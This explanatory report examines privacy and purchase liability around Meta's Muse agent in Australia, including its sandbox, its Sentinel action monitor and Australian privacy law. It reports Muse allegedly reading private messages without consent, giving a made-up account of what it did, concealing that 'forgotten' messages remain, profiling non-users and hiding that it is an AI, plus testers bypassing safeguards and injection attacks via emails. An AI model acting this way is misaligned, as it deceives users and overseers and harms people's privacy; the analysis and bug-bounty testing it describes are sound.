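# Privacy and purchase liability at the Australian launch of Meta's Muse agent

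## The Australian launch of Muse and what experts warned

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Australia on 18 November 2026. A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person, such as sending email or buying goods, instead of only answering questions. Muse is most useful when it has access to accounts that hold a lot of private information, and it can spend its user's money. Australians who sign up therefore have to worry about how safe that access is and who pays when a booking or purchase goes wrong.

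An AI agent can take actions that a chatbot leaves to the user, such as sending an email it has drafted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the federal government's cyber security body, describes agentic AI as software that connects to other systems and can reason, plan and act without a person approving each step, according to Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*. Muse fits that description only in part. Meta says the agent asks the user before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something. Muse can do much of the work leading up to those actions, such as searching and comparing, without asking for approval.

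Only adults can use Muse in Australia. It works on iOS, Android, the web and a Mac app, and Meta plans to add support for its AI glasses. Meta says the free version covers most of what people need, and it offers subscriptions for those who want more. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*, citing Reuters, reported that the paid tiers in the United States cost US$20 or US$100 a month. Muse launched in the United States on 8 September and reached Canada and Singapore before Australia. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported its arrival in Canada on 18 September, and *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen* (Siew, 2026) reported its arrival in Singapore on 29 October.

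Nine companies joined the Australian launch as local partners. They are the retailers Kogan, Officeworks and MECCA (a beauty chain), the event ticket seller Ticketek, the cashback service ShopBack, the property listing sites Domain and realestate.com.au, the design software company Canva, and the fitness app SWEAT.

Muse may not yet be able to buy from every listed partner, because Meta is releasing the partner features progressively, some of them after launch. The two property companies talk about finding listings, and Officeworks' Andy Mossop said only that the company was "looking forward to exploring" what AI could do for its customers. Ticketek's Karen Chapple told Dynamic Business that venues and content owners would get "stronger demand, richer data and more ways to reach audiences". The richer data is presumably about the people who buy tickets, but she did not say in her statement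 what it would include or whether any of it would come from Muse.

### Warnings about access

The Australian warning is about AI agents in general. The evidence about Muse itself comes from Reuters' reporting on Meta's own tests and dates from the American launch.

The law firm Mallesons gives the general warning in *Agentic AI*, subtitled "rogue agents, real liability". The paper describes agents as generative AI with access to tools and more freedom to act, and argues that this autonomy creates new risks and amplifies existing ones. That is hard to dispute as a claim about how agents work, since an agent that misunderstands a request may act on it, whereas a chatbot would produce a bad draft. But the firm is writing about organisations that deploy agents, many of which, by its account, are still experimenting. The paper therefore helps explain the source of the risk to a Muse user, but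 not its size. The firm also expected enthusiasm for agents, and pressure to deploy them at scale, to grow in 2026, but this business forecast has no bearing on whether any particular agent is safe.

Some Australian businesses were wary of AI decisions well before Muse arrived. The research company Fifth Quadrant surveys small and medium-sized firms every month for the National AI Centre. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 43% of the firms said they had adopted AI to some degree, but more complex uses, including agents, were still rare. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, around 65% cited distrust of its decisions or a strong preference for keeping people in control. The survey asked business owners about their own operations, so it is at best a rough guide to how shoppers will feel about Muse.

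Meta's general answer to worries about access is the promise in its September announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that each person stays in control of their agent and decides how much access it gets. Users do have some control and can, for example, let Muse read email without letting it send any. But Dynamic Business reported that the links to Facebook, Instagram and Threads are automatic for anyone who keeps those accounts together in one Accounts Centre, Meta's hub for linked accounts, so not every connection begins with a separate decision. Users also have an incentive to grant access, because Meta is selling an agent that works across the apps people use daily and learns from their conversations, and those who withhold access get less of that.

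Choice also doesn't protect users from faults in the agent itself, and there is some evidence of such faults in Muse. Reuters reported that Meta delayed the original launch after internal testing raised concerns about how the agent handled sensitive information. According to ChannelNews, which relayed the report, employees who tested the agent found security vulnerabilities, reliability problems and ways to get around the safeguards. This evidence carries more weight than a prediction because it concerns things that happened. However, it is second-hand, does not include how often the problems occurred, and describes a version of Muse that Meta had not yet released.

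Meta replied that it believed Muse had reached the minimum safety threshold for release, but that the system can still make mistakes. This fairly modest claim leaves open which of the reported faults Meta had fixed. The company also promised an encrypted version later in 2026, with extra protection for data and conversations. It lets users opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, though this protects only those who find and use the option.

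### The question of who pays

Meta's main safeguard for spending is user approval, which it says Muse needs for every purchase. One payment option is a single-use virtual card with a limit set at the amount the user approved. This is a reasonable defence against an agent that buys things nobody asked for or pays more than it should. It does much less for someone who approves a purchase that the agent has got wrong. If Muse finds a hotel room for the wrong weekend and the user approves it after glancing at the price, the charge will match the approval even though the room is no use.

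Meta accepts that Muse will make some mistakes of this sort. Justin Lee, chief product officer of launch partner ShopBack, described one reason to expect them when he told Dynamic Business that good information is harder for agents to find because the web was built for people to read, not for agents to act on.

Meta may also gain a financial interest in what Muse buys. Muse carries no advertising, but a Meta executive named Wang said in September that the company was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in additional revenue, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

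At the Australian launch, Will Easton, the managing director of Meta Australia and New Zealand, said Muse would help with everything from buying the perfect gift to booking a holiday, and was "designed to take work off Australians’ plates". He did not say in that statement who would bear the cost if the agent booked the wrong holiday.

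## What Muse can read and do once accounts are connected

Muse can reach an account once its user sets up a connector, which lets the agent read from another service or act in it. Meta has built connectors for email, its own apps and other systems such as cars and homes. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) gives the fullest description of what happens to the data once an account is connected. Tarek Sheasha, a software engineer and vice-president at Meta, describes the system as it stood at the American launch in September. His description is good evidence of how Meta meant Muse to work, but weaker evidence of how it behaves with real people's accounts.

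### What the user grants

Axios reported that users can let Muse only read their email or also send it, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Someone planning a holiday could in principle give Muse access to a calendar for just one week.

Even read-only access to an inbox can expose bank notices, medical letters, links for resetting other passwords, and years of messages that other people wrote. Permission to send adds a different risk, because Muse can then write to those people in the user's name.

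Muse can also reach services that Meta has not built a connector for. According to Sheasha, it can write its own connector for a service that offers an interface to other software. It also has a web browser where it can fill out forms and users can type in their passwords themselves. The automatic links through Accounts Centre may already give it access to Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Restricting what Muse can read does not change what Meta may do with the conversations. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), which covers the European launch on 7 December, describes three separate decisions: what Muse can read for a task, whether Meta can use conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase.

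### Messages that users did not expect Muse to see

In September Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without his asking it to, and he believed it had bypassed these permissions. Other outlets described the incident more strongly. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) alleged that Muse was uploading old and new messages to Meta's cloud, even when told not to. TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* added that the agent had lied about what it was doing.

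Meta disputed the story. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without the user's consent.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether this was technically possible. Manton Reece develops Micro.blog, whose Mac app, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox (a restriction that confines an app largely to its own files). He added code to the app that tried to open the Messages database on his own computer. macOS blocked this, as it does unless the user has granted Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app open most of the computer's files. He then tried to go through a second app that might already have that access. This time macOS asked him to confirm, and he thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

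Reece's test is good evidence that an ordinary Mac app cannot secretly take someone's messages. But he ran it with his own app on his own machine, and he accepted that it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong on Aten's. Muse may have had a permission that covered more than Aten realised, although nobody has shown this. If so, Muse did not bypass the Mac's protections, but Aten, a technology columnist, still failed to foresee what he had allowed, and most users know less about these settings than he does.

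Muse first explained that it had been reading Aten's notifications, but Reece concluded that it had made this up. An agent's account of its own behaviour is therefore poor evidence for or against the company. Users who want to know what happened would do better to check the audit trail, which Meta says shows everything Muse has done and plans to do.

Three days after the Australian launch, Ma (2026) relayed a similar story in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* Surprising messages from Muse were reportedly unnerving Meta's own employees. One said that Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

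Muse could have seen the sister's request without breaking Signal's encryption, which protects a message on its way between two phones. The recipient's phone has to decrypt the message for her to read it, and other software may then be able to see the text, for example in a notification. Muse could also have picked up the request from another account. The story comes from one person and reached Fortune second-hand, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, a Meta employee is presumably better placed than most people to know what she had connected, and she was surprised.

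### Inside the Secure VM

Meta knew before the launch that giving Muse access to people's accounts could cause problems. Sheasha writes that employees had been using Muse since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars "didn’t always work out as planned". That fits the faults Reuters reported from Meta's internal tests, but Sheasha gives no examples, so it is unclear whether both describe the same problems.

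Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent would make mistakes and might be attacked. Each user's Muse runs on Muse Secure VM, a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A virtual machine is a computer created in software, and many can share one physical server. The separation is meant to stop one person's agent from reaching another person's data.

Muse Secure VM is also divided internally. The agent works in a compartment that Sheasha calls the runtime cell, which also holds the user's working files and the tools Muse runs. More sensitive data and the security services sit outside the cell. If Muse gained full administrator rights inside the cell, it would still have only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta needs this separation because the cell handles unvetted material, such as incoming email and web pages.

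When a user asks Muse to find a flight confirmation, it fetches messages through the email connector and stores them in the VM. The AI model then needs the relevant text to work out an answer. Sheasha says that Muse sends limited data out of the VM when necessary, either to run the model or for telemetry (technical data about how the system is working). This limited data could still include the whole text of an email if the task requires it. Separate models check requests to the main model and its responses for signs of attack and other serious risks.

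So the VM keeps other users' agents out, but its contents do not all stay inside, and Meta runs the machine.

### What Sentinel checks

Muse's outgoing actions pass through Sentinel, a second agent on the same machine that Muse cannot override. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and that Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. That permission covers a single action, such as sending a drafted email, and is separate from the general permission the user gave when connecting the account.

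Meta lets Muse carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised without asking again. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. The compromise seems sensible, but it depends heavily on how the system classifies actions as sensitive, because a message that looks routine can still reveal something private.

There is one reported case of roughly that kind, in which a user said Muse had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* cited it as a cautionary tale. Sending an address is a normal part of arranging a collection, so a system that looks for suspicious behaviour might well let it pass. It is harder for software to judge whether the seller wanted that buyer to have the address.

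Sentinel also offers less protection against what Muse does with information it has already collected. Once the user lets Muse read an inbox, the agent can draw and record conclusions about the people in it without contacting anyone.

Emails, web pages and other outside content can mislead an agent into doing something its user never asked for. Before the launch, Meta tested Muse against such attempts using its own simulated attacks and a private programme that paid security researchers for finding flaws. It opened that programme to everyone on launch day, with rewards of up to US$300,000, including up to US$130,000 for misleading the agent in a way that affects one user. Paying outsiders to look for flaws is good practice, and the size of the rewards suggests that Meta doesn't consider the problem solved.

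### Why hiding passwords helps less than it seems

Meta says that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. The system keeps both in secure storage, including passwords that people type into the browser, and lets Muse use them without seeing them.

That is a worthwhile protection for the password itself. If Muse can't see a password, it can't copy it into an email or repeat it in a conversation, and an attacker can't get it by misleading Muse.

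Keeping the password from Muse does not restrict what it can do in an account that is already open. A service uses the password to check who is logging in, then carries out the instructions it receives through the open connection. Muse can read, send or delete whatever that connection allows, so it could still do just as much damage by, for example, sending an email to the wrong person.

Axios recalled an example involving a different agent. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. By her account, she had let the agent in herself, so hiding her password from it would not have saved the files. Once an account is open, Muse users rely for protection on the permission they chose and on Sentinel's checks, so the choice between "read" and "read and send" matters a good deal.

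### The profiles Muse builds

Muse keeps notes on what it reads. Meta presents this as a convenience, saying Muse can recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, or turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Memory makes the assistant more useful, but to remember a friend's allergy, Muse has to keep information about that friend.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the instructions that Meta gives the agent and found that every hour Muse updates its profiles of the user, people the user has mentioned in chats, and people who appear in messages and emails it has read. The profiles record how people met, what interests they share and what they have argued about, including "tensions and alliances" within a social group.

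The instructions also direct Muse to infer goals that a user has never stated, and to work out which kinds of prompts that user responds to. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. Muse analyses the day's conversations every night. Inferring goals goes beyond remembering what users tell it, because the inferences may be wrong and users may never think to check them.

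Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relayed a separate WIRED report with similar findings, including the hourly updates and notes on ways to strengthen relationships. The instructions are very likely genuine, since two newsrooms read the same kind of instructions, and a Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings. The instructions cannot show how full or accurate the typical profile is.

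TIME could read the instructions because they are in files and session logs that anyone with Muse can open through its file browser and export. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, said Meta wanted people to be able to see the files Muse writes and explore how the system works. This openness counts in Meta's favour, and few companies would make it so easy for reporters to find unflattering material. But TIME doubted that most users know about the files, and if they don't, being able to open them won't protect many people.

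Meta also instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with its user, partly by picking up on inside jokes, and never to call itself AI in voice mode. People may well say more to an agent that behaves like a friend, and what they say can end up in the profiles.

Meta's position is weakest on people who never signed up. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, pointed out that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to what Muse remembers about their friends, family and contacts. That figure is Meta's total audience, not a count of profiles, and TIME put Muse's users at about 4 million in early October. Even so, one user's inbox can contain information about hundreds of other people.

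Meta told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share", and repeated that each person stays in control of their own Muse. Both statements are about the user. Someone who emails a friend about a divorce has chosen to tell the friend, but has no setting that keeps the email out of the friend's Muse. In practice the friend decides, though whether the friend can consent on the sender's behalf is a question for privacy law.

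### Advertising, training and access by Meta

Meta has tried to make privacy a selling point for Muse. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, called this a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data. Reece thought no amount of technical evidence would reassure people who remember Meta's earlier privacy violations.

Meta says that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data in their VM, with the company's ad systems. Users don't have to change a setting to get this protection. But Muse also acts on Facebook and Instagram, which keep their own records of what happens there. If Muse contacts a seller on Marketplace, it is not obvious that the promise covers the record this leaves on Facebook.

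By default, Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse, as Freedom of the Press Foundation noted in September, citing a Meta help page. That was before the Australian launch, so Australians may want to check the setting.

Meta also collects what it calls lessons from users' agents. According to the instructions that TIME read, agents on many VMs "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. Muse is supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Sharing lessons seems to conflict with the promise that no one else's agent can reach a user's VM. Meta replied that it uses the de-identified lessons to improve the product overall and does not pass them directly from one VM to another.

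That reply is consistent with the promise, since a lesson can reach other agents through Meta without any of them opening the user's files. But some of what Muse learns from private conversations still leaves the VM, and privacy then depends on the agent removing everything that could identify someone. A detailed story about a family dispute may still be recognisable without names. Meta's reply to TIME also left unclear whether opting out of training stops the lessons.

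Meta did not promise in its September announcement that employees or contractors will never read what is in a VM. Its plans for an encrypted version, Muse Confidential VM, imply that the company can technically access the data now. In that version, only the user will hold the key, so that "not even Meta can access it". SiliconANGLE reported that each machine will run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that hides data even from whoever operates the computer, and that users will manage the keys locally.

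Muse Confidential VM was not yet available when TIME reported on 6 October, and Meta does not appear to have released it by early December. Australians who connect accounts today therefore have to trust Meta's internal rules on who may look at their data. Encryption would remove much of the need for that trust, but Muse could still profile the user's friends or send a bad email, because it would still have to read the data to do its work.

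### Disconnecting and forgetting

Meta says users can change a permission or disconnect a service at any time. Disconnecting an email account should stop Muse from fetching new messages, but it may not delete the old ones. The VM stores data from connected services, and Muse may have written notes about the people in those messages. Meta does not commit in its announcement to deleting either the data or the notes when the connection ends. Users who want them deleted can check the file browser after disconnecting to see what remains.

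The user can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, but TIME found that this does not necessarily erase the message in which the user first mentioned them. Muse's instructions appear to tell it not to point out that the original messages may remain visible in the chat, or to present this as something it failed to erase.

One can defend the design, since many products treat deleting a memory and deleting a chat as different operations, and a user who can still see the old message can find out that it is there. Telling the agent not to mention the difference is much harder to defend. Someone who asks Muse to forget a medical diagnosis probably wants it gone altogether, and may well stop looking once Muse says it has forgotten.

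Users may be able to do less about information that has already left the VM. Meta has not described any way to recall a de-identified lesson once Muse has shared it, or to remove a conversation's effect from a model trained on it. The training setting is therefore worth changing before connecting an inbox.

### Limits on access from Singapore

In January 2026, several months before Muse went on sale, Singapore's government regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends limits on what agents can access. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents and is not about Muse, but a person with one agent can apply much of it.

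The framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data. For a Muse user, that means connecting only the accounts a task needs, with read-only permission where reading is enough, and disconnecting them afterwards. Muse can't profile people from an inbox it has never opened or send a mistaken email from an account it can only read. On a Mac, limiting access would also mean refusing Full Disk Access, which would keep Muse out of the Messages database if Reece is right.

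It also recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and requiring human approval at significant points. Meta has built approval steps into Muse for emails and purchases. These can stop a message from going to the wrong person if the user reads it before agreeing. They would not have prevented the hourly profiling, because Muse does not need the user's approval for any part of it.

It also suggests letting agents use only services on an approved list. If an email misled Muse, the list could stop it from sending private data to an unfamiliar site. This restriction would be awkward for an agent that people use to shop around, since the best price may be at a shop that is not on the list.

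## How Australian privacy law applies to Muse

The Privacy Act 1988 is Australia's federal law on how organisations handle personal information. Its main rules are the thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which cover collecting, using, disclosing, securing and correcting that information. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces them. They protect everyone whose information an organisation handles, including people who were never its customers, so they matter to a Muse user's friends as well as to the user. No Australian court appears to have applied them to a personal AI agent yet, and several of the most important questions for Muse are undecided.

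### Why the Act covers Meta

The Act applies to most organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. For it to cover a foreign company, the company must also have an "Australian link", and carrying on business in Australia is enough. Meta offers Muse to Australians, signed up nine local partners for the launch and has a managing director for the region, so it would struggle to deny the link.

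The American parent company denied that the Privacy Act applied to it when the OAIC sued over the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2022 the Full Federal Court found an arguable case that the company carried on business in Australia, partly because it installed cookies on Australians' devices. The OAIC also had to show that the company collected or held the information in Australia. Parliament dropped that requirement in December 2022, so Meta could not now avoid the Act by keeping Australians' data overseas.

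Meta might argue instead that each user, not Meta, collects the information that goes into their agent. It gives every user a separate machine and repeatedly says that people control their own Muse. But an organisation "holds" information under the Act if it possesses or controls the record, and Meta runs the machines. Meta also wrote the instructions that make Muse update its profiles of people every hour. Meta's argument may be stronger once it releases the encrypted version, because only the user will hold the key, though the profiles will still exist because Meta designed Muse to write them.

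### Consent and the one-tap connection

Under APP 3, Meta can collect most personal information without consent if the collection is reasonably necessary for one of its functions or activities and is done lawfully and fairly. An assistant can't answer questions about an inbox without reading it, so Meta should be able to justify fetching email for a user who has asked it to.

The rule is stricter for sensitive information, which includes a person's health, religious beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Meta generally needs consent to collect it. A few years of anyone's email will contain some, such as a reminder from a psychologist or a receipt for union dues, and Muse can't identify those messages without opening them. So in practice Meta needs valid consent for the connection as a whole.

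Consent can be express or implied. Under the OAIC's guidelines, it is valid only if it is current and specific, and the person has the capacity to decide, understands what they are agreeing to and has a real choice. Suppose an Australian connects Gmail with one tap, on a screen explaining that Muse will read email to help with tasks. Muse is for adults, so capacity will rarely be a problem. The choice is reasonably real if people can use the rest of the product without connecting an inbox.

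That tap probably counts as consent to finding a flight confirmation. It is much weaker consent to the hourly profiles, or to notes on which prompts the user responds to, because people can't agree to something they have never heard of. A sentence buried in a long privacy policy would not help much. Meta could largely fix the problem by asking for consent to profiling on a separate, plainly worded screen, though some users would presumably refuse. The automatic links through Accounts Centre are harder to defend because the user may not tap anything.

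Consent can also become outdated. A permission that expires after a week is good evidence of what the user wants during that week, but an open-ended permission given in November 2026 is weak evidence of what the same person would accept in 2028, after Muse has gained new abilities.

Under the OAIC's 2024 guidance on commercial AI products, inferring personal information counts as collecting it. On that view, if Muse infers from pharmacy receipts that its user is pregnant and records this, Meta has collected new health information and needs consent for that as well. The guidance is the regulator's reading of the Act, and a court could disagree.

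### Notice, use and overseas transfer

APP 5 requires Meta to take reasonable steps to tell people that it is collecting their information and why. It should do so before or during the collection, or as soon as practicable afterwards. Meta can tell users most of this on the sign-up and connection screens, but the dispute over Jason Aten's Mac messages shows that those screens may not be enough. Even if Muse used a permission he had granted, an Australian in his position could ask whether Meta had made clear how much that permission covered.

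Under APP 6, Meta may use or disclose the information for the purpose for which it was collected. Using or disclosing it for another purpose generally requires consent, unless the person would reasonably expect it and the new purpose is related to the original one. For sensitive information, this exception applies only if the two purposes are directly related.

Meta's default of training its models on people's interactions with Muse has to pass this test. The company can argue that people now expect AI developers to do this, and it offers an opt-out. That argument is reasonable for a request to book a table but weak for a conversation about a diagnosis, because improving a product for everyone is not directly related to helping one person with an illness. The OAIC advises developers who can't clearly show that people expect such training to seek consent or offer a meaningful, informed chance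 to opt out, which a setting that many users never see barely provides.

The lessons Muse shares with Meta fall outside the Act only if nobody in them is reasonably identifiable, and removing names may not be enough.

Under APP 8, an organisation that discloses personal information to someone overseas must take reasonable steps to make sure the recipient follows the APPs, and it is usually liable if the recipient does not. This rule may not help Muse users much if the American company collects an Australian's email directly and keeps it on its own servers in the United States, because the company has then moved the data without disclosing it to anyone else. The user then depends on the Act applying to the American company itself. APP 8 would matter more if Meta passed the data to a foreign contractor.

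Parliament created a shortcut in 2024 that lets the government approve countries with similar protections. *Privacy Reforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the government had approved none by March 2026.

### Security, access and deletion

APP 11 requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, so a leak would not by itself put Meta in breach. The separate machines, Sentinel and the rewards for finding flaws all help Meta show that it took such steps. The faults that employees reportedly found before the launch would weaken its case if it released Muse without fixing them. Parliament added APP 11.3 in 2024 to make clear that reasonable steps include technical and organisational measures, but Hughes found no Privacy Commissioner decisions on it as of March 2026, so companies have little indication of how it will be applied.

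If a breach is likely to cause serious harm, Meta must also notify the OAIC and the people affected.

An organisation must destroy or de-identify information that it no longer needs for any permitted purpose. This rule is relevant to old email that stays in the VM after the user disconnects an account. Meta could argue that Muse still needs the messages to answer questions, but that is hard to defend once the user has told Muse to forget them.

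Users can ask for access to their information under APP 12 and for correction under APP 13. Muse's file browser already lets them see much of this information, though it may not show data that Meta keeps outside the VM. Correction could help if a profile wrongly describes two sisters as estranged. Neither principle gives people a general right to have accurate information deleted.

### A friend's illness

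Suppose Priya emails her friend Tom that she has cancer. Tom has connected his inbox to Muse, so Muse reads the message, stores it and adds the illness to its profile of Priya. A month later, Tom asks Muse to organise a dinner, and Muse writes to another guest suggesting an early start because Priya's chemotherapy makes her tired.

Priya's illness is sensitive information about her, so APP 3 requires her consent. Tom can agree to Meta collecting information about him, but his tap does not give Priya's consent. She did choose to tell Tom, but that would be a weak basis for implying consent to a profile on Meta's computers, particularly as she may not know that he uses Muse.

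APP 3 covers only information that an organisation solicits. Muse requests Tom's messages from Gmail, and under the Act a request for a kind of information can cover the particular items that arrive with it, so the email about Priya's cancer may count as solicited. Meta could argue that it never asked for this news. If a court agreed that the email was unsolicited, APP 4 would require Meta to destroy or de-identify any information it could not have collected under APP 3, if doing so is lawful and reasonable. Neither principle clearly allows Meta to keep a note of Priya's cancer.

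This reasoning seems to put every webmail provider in breach, because they all store emails about other people's illnesses. A court would probably look for a reading that allows ordinary email. It could distinguish storing a message for its recipient from making a new record about its sender. Meta would then be fairly safe in holding Priya's email for Tom, but much less safe in profiling her.

APP 5 also requires Meta to take reasonable steps to notify Priya, though sometimes no steps are reasonable. Meta can fairly say it has no sensible way to contact everyone who appears in its users' email, and a message from Meta about her cancer would probably upset Priya more than silence. Meta could still publish a clear explanation for people who don't use Muse.

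Whether Meta disclosed Priya's information in the dinner message depends largely on whether Tom approved it. If Muse showed Tom the draft and he approved it, he told the other guest about the chemotherapy much as if he had typed the message himself. If Muse sent it under a general permission, without asking him, Meta's system made the choice. Meta would then have to show that Priya would reasonably expect the disclosure, or find another exception, and it would probably struggle to do either.

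The APPs are unlikely to affect Tom in either case, because they do not apply to individuals who handle information only for their personal, family or household affairs. *Privacy Reform*, a 2026 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, confirms this and notes one exception, the privacy tort. The exemption is sensible, since people would otherwise need a legal basis to talk about their friends. But Meta can't rely on Tom's exemption for a commercial service, and Tom would lose it if he used Muse for work. For example, a psychologist who connected an inbox containing patients' emails would have to follow the APPs, because they bind private health providers of any size.

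Priya has the same rights of access and correction as a customer, but to use them she has to suspect that there are notes about her in other people's VMs. Meta would then have to find those notes to answer her request, and it could refuse access that would unreasonably affect Tom's privacy.

### Suing for an invasion of privacy

Before 2025, the Privacy Act did more to regulate organisations than to give people a right they could enforce themselves, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Parliament changed this with the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, which created a statutory tort (a civil wrong for which one person can sue another) for serious invasions of privacy. The tort came into force on 10 June 2025 and has five elements, according to Astris Law's *Australia Finally Has a Privacy Tort* (2026). It applies to individuals as well as companies, so Priya could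 in principle sue both Tom and Meta.

She would first have to show an invasion of her privacy, either by intrusion into her seclusion or by misuse of information about her. Misuse includes collecting, using and disclosing information, so the profile and the dinner message could both qualify. She must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That expectation is strong for news of a cancer diagnosis in an email to one friend, but it would be weaker if she had already posted the news on Facebook.

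The invasion must also have been intentional or reckless, which will protect most Muse users. Recklessness means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. If Tom connected his inbox without thinking about his friends, he was careless at worst. Meta is more exposed because it instructed Muse to profile people who appear in messages. It would answer that it meant to help Tom remember his friends, and that it built Sentinel to prevent harmful disclosures.

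Priya's claim against Meta may well fail because the invasion of privacy was not serious enough. Courts consider, among other things, how much offence, distress or harm to dignity the invasion was likely to cause an ordinary person. A note that only Tom can open is probably not serious enough, and neither is telling a dinner guest who already knows, but telling Priya's employer might be.

Finally, the public interest in her privacy must outweigh any competing public interest, such as freedom of expression. Neither Tom nor Meta can point to a strong competing public interest when the information is about a private person's cancer. On these facts, the tort protects Priya better against a damaging disclosure than against profiling. Her claim against Tom is strongest if he read the draft, saw the diagnosis and approved it anyway.

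Priya would not have to prove financial loss. She would normally have to sue within a year of learning about the invasion and within three years of when it happened, deadlines that are hard to meet when the evidence is in someone else's agent. Consent is a defence, but Digital Rights Watch's *2025 Privacy Reform Explainer* (2025) pointed out that OAIC rulings on concepts such as consent do not bind courts in tort cases. Meta could therefore lose a complaint at the OAIC and still win in court, or the reverse.

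Little case law exists to settle these questions. In the Kurraba case, a judge ordered a man to take down material about the plaintiffs and a development, and to publish no more of it for the time being. The case was still awaiting a final decision when ACC, an association of company lawyers, described it. The dispute concerned deliberate publication, which is very different from software profiling someone's friends.

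The privacy scholars Barbara McDonald and David Rolph objected to the government's decision to exempt the media from the tort, according to the Queensland legal magazine QLS Proctor. Their objection does not affect Muse, because neither Meta nor Tom would be acting as a journalist.

### The rule on automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, APPs 1.7 to 1.9 require organisations to describe some automated decisions in their privacy policies. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind drew attention to the new rules in *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (Kind, 2026), two days before they were due to start. The rules apply when an organisation arranges for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. They cover only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or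 interests.

Most of what Muse does will not meet that last condition. Picking a birthday present or drafting a reply to an invitation has no significant effect on anyone's rights. A larger task might, such as shortlisting rental homes. If Muse leaves some homes out because of what it has read about the user's income, it could affect where the user lives.

The user's approval does not exempt such a task from the rule, because shortlisting can be directly related to the decision even if the user makes the final choice. Meta could argue that Parliament meant the rule to cover an organisation's own decisions, such as a bank refusing a loan, and not a customer's decision to rent a flat. The wording does not clearly limit the rule in that way, and no court has decided the point.

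Even if the rule applies, its requirements are modest. Meta's privacy policy would have to list the kinds of information and decisions involved. Meta would not have to explain why Muse left out a particular flat, or offer a review by a person.

### The 2026 reform proposals

The government has proposed changes that would help Priya more. On 31 August 2026 it released a draft law, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*. Submissions closed on 18 September, and the department said the government would consider the bill further. The government does not appear to have introduced it to Parliament by early December, so none of it binds Meta yet.

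The draft would replace much of the current law on collection, use and disclosure with a single test of whether the handling of personal information is fair and reasonable. Organisations would have to consider what a reasonable person would expect, how open they are about their purposes, whether less information would be enough, and whether the person has a genuine choice. Meta would have trouble defending the profile of Priya on most of these points. She has no choice about the profile and probably does not expect it.

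Organisations would also have to weigh the harm to the person against the benefits. The draft mentions benefits to that person and to the organisation, which in this example are Priya and Meta. But the profile mainly benefits Tom, who is neither. Meta could still ask a court to consider his benefit, because the list of factors is not exhaustive, but the omission is odd in a law meant to deal with AI.

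The draft would amend the Act to adopt the OAIC's view that an organisation can collect information by deriving it. In the consultation paper's example, a company takes an order for a halal meal, which alone would not count as information about religion. If the company later inferred the customer's beliefs from the order to send marketing about a religious festival, it would have collected sensitive information. Much the same reasoning would apply to Muse's notes. An email about a hospital visit might not clearly reveal an illness, but Meta would need consent once Muse recorded a conclusion about one.

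Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The Attorney-General's Department expects that preselected settings would usually fall short, so Meta's training default would be a weak basis for consent wherever Meta needs it. An exception would cover sensitive information that an organisation strictly needs to provide a service, but only if the person concerned has requested that service. Meta could therefore perhaps rely on the exception for Tom's illness but not for Priya's.

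Large digital platforms would have to delete personal information on request. A company would count as one if it ran a covered online service and its group had revenue of at least A$500 million, and Meta's revenue is far above that. Priya could request deletion without ever having signed up. Meta could refuse if deletion were technically infeasible, and it might well claim this about information already used to train a model.

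Meta could not avoid these duties by calling itself Tom's data processor. The draft has an exemption for companies that process data on another organisation's written instructions, but both parties must be organisations or agencies subject to the APPs, and Tom is a private individual who is not subject to them.

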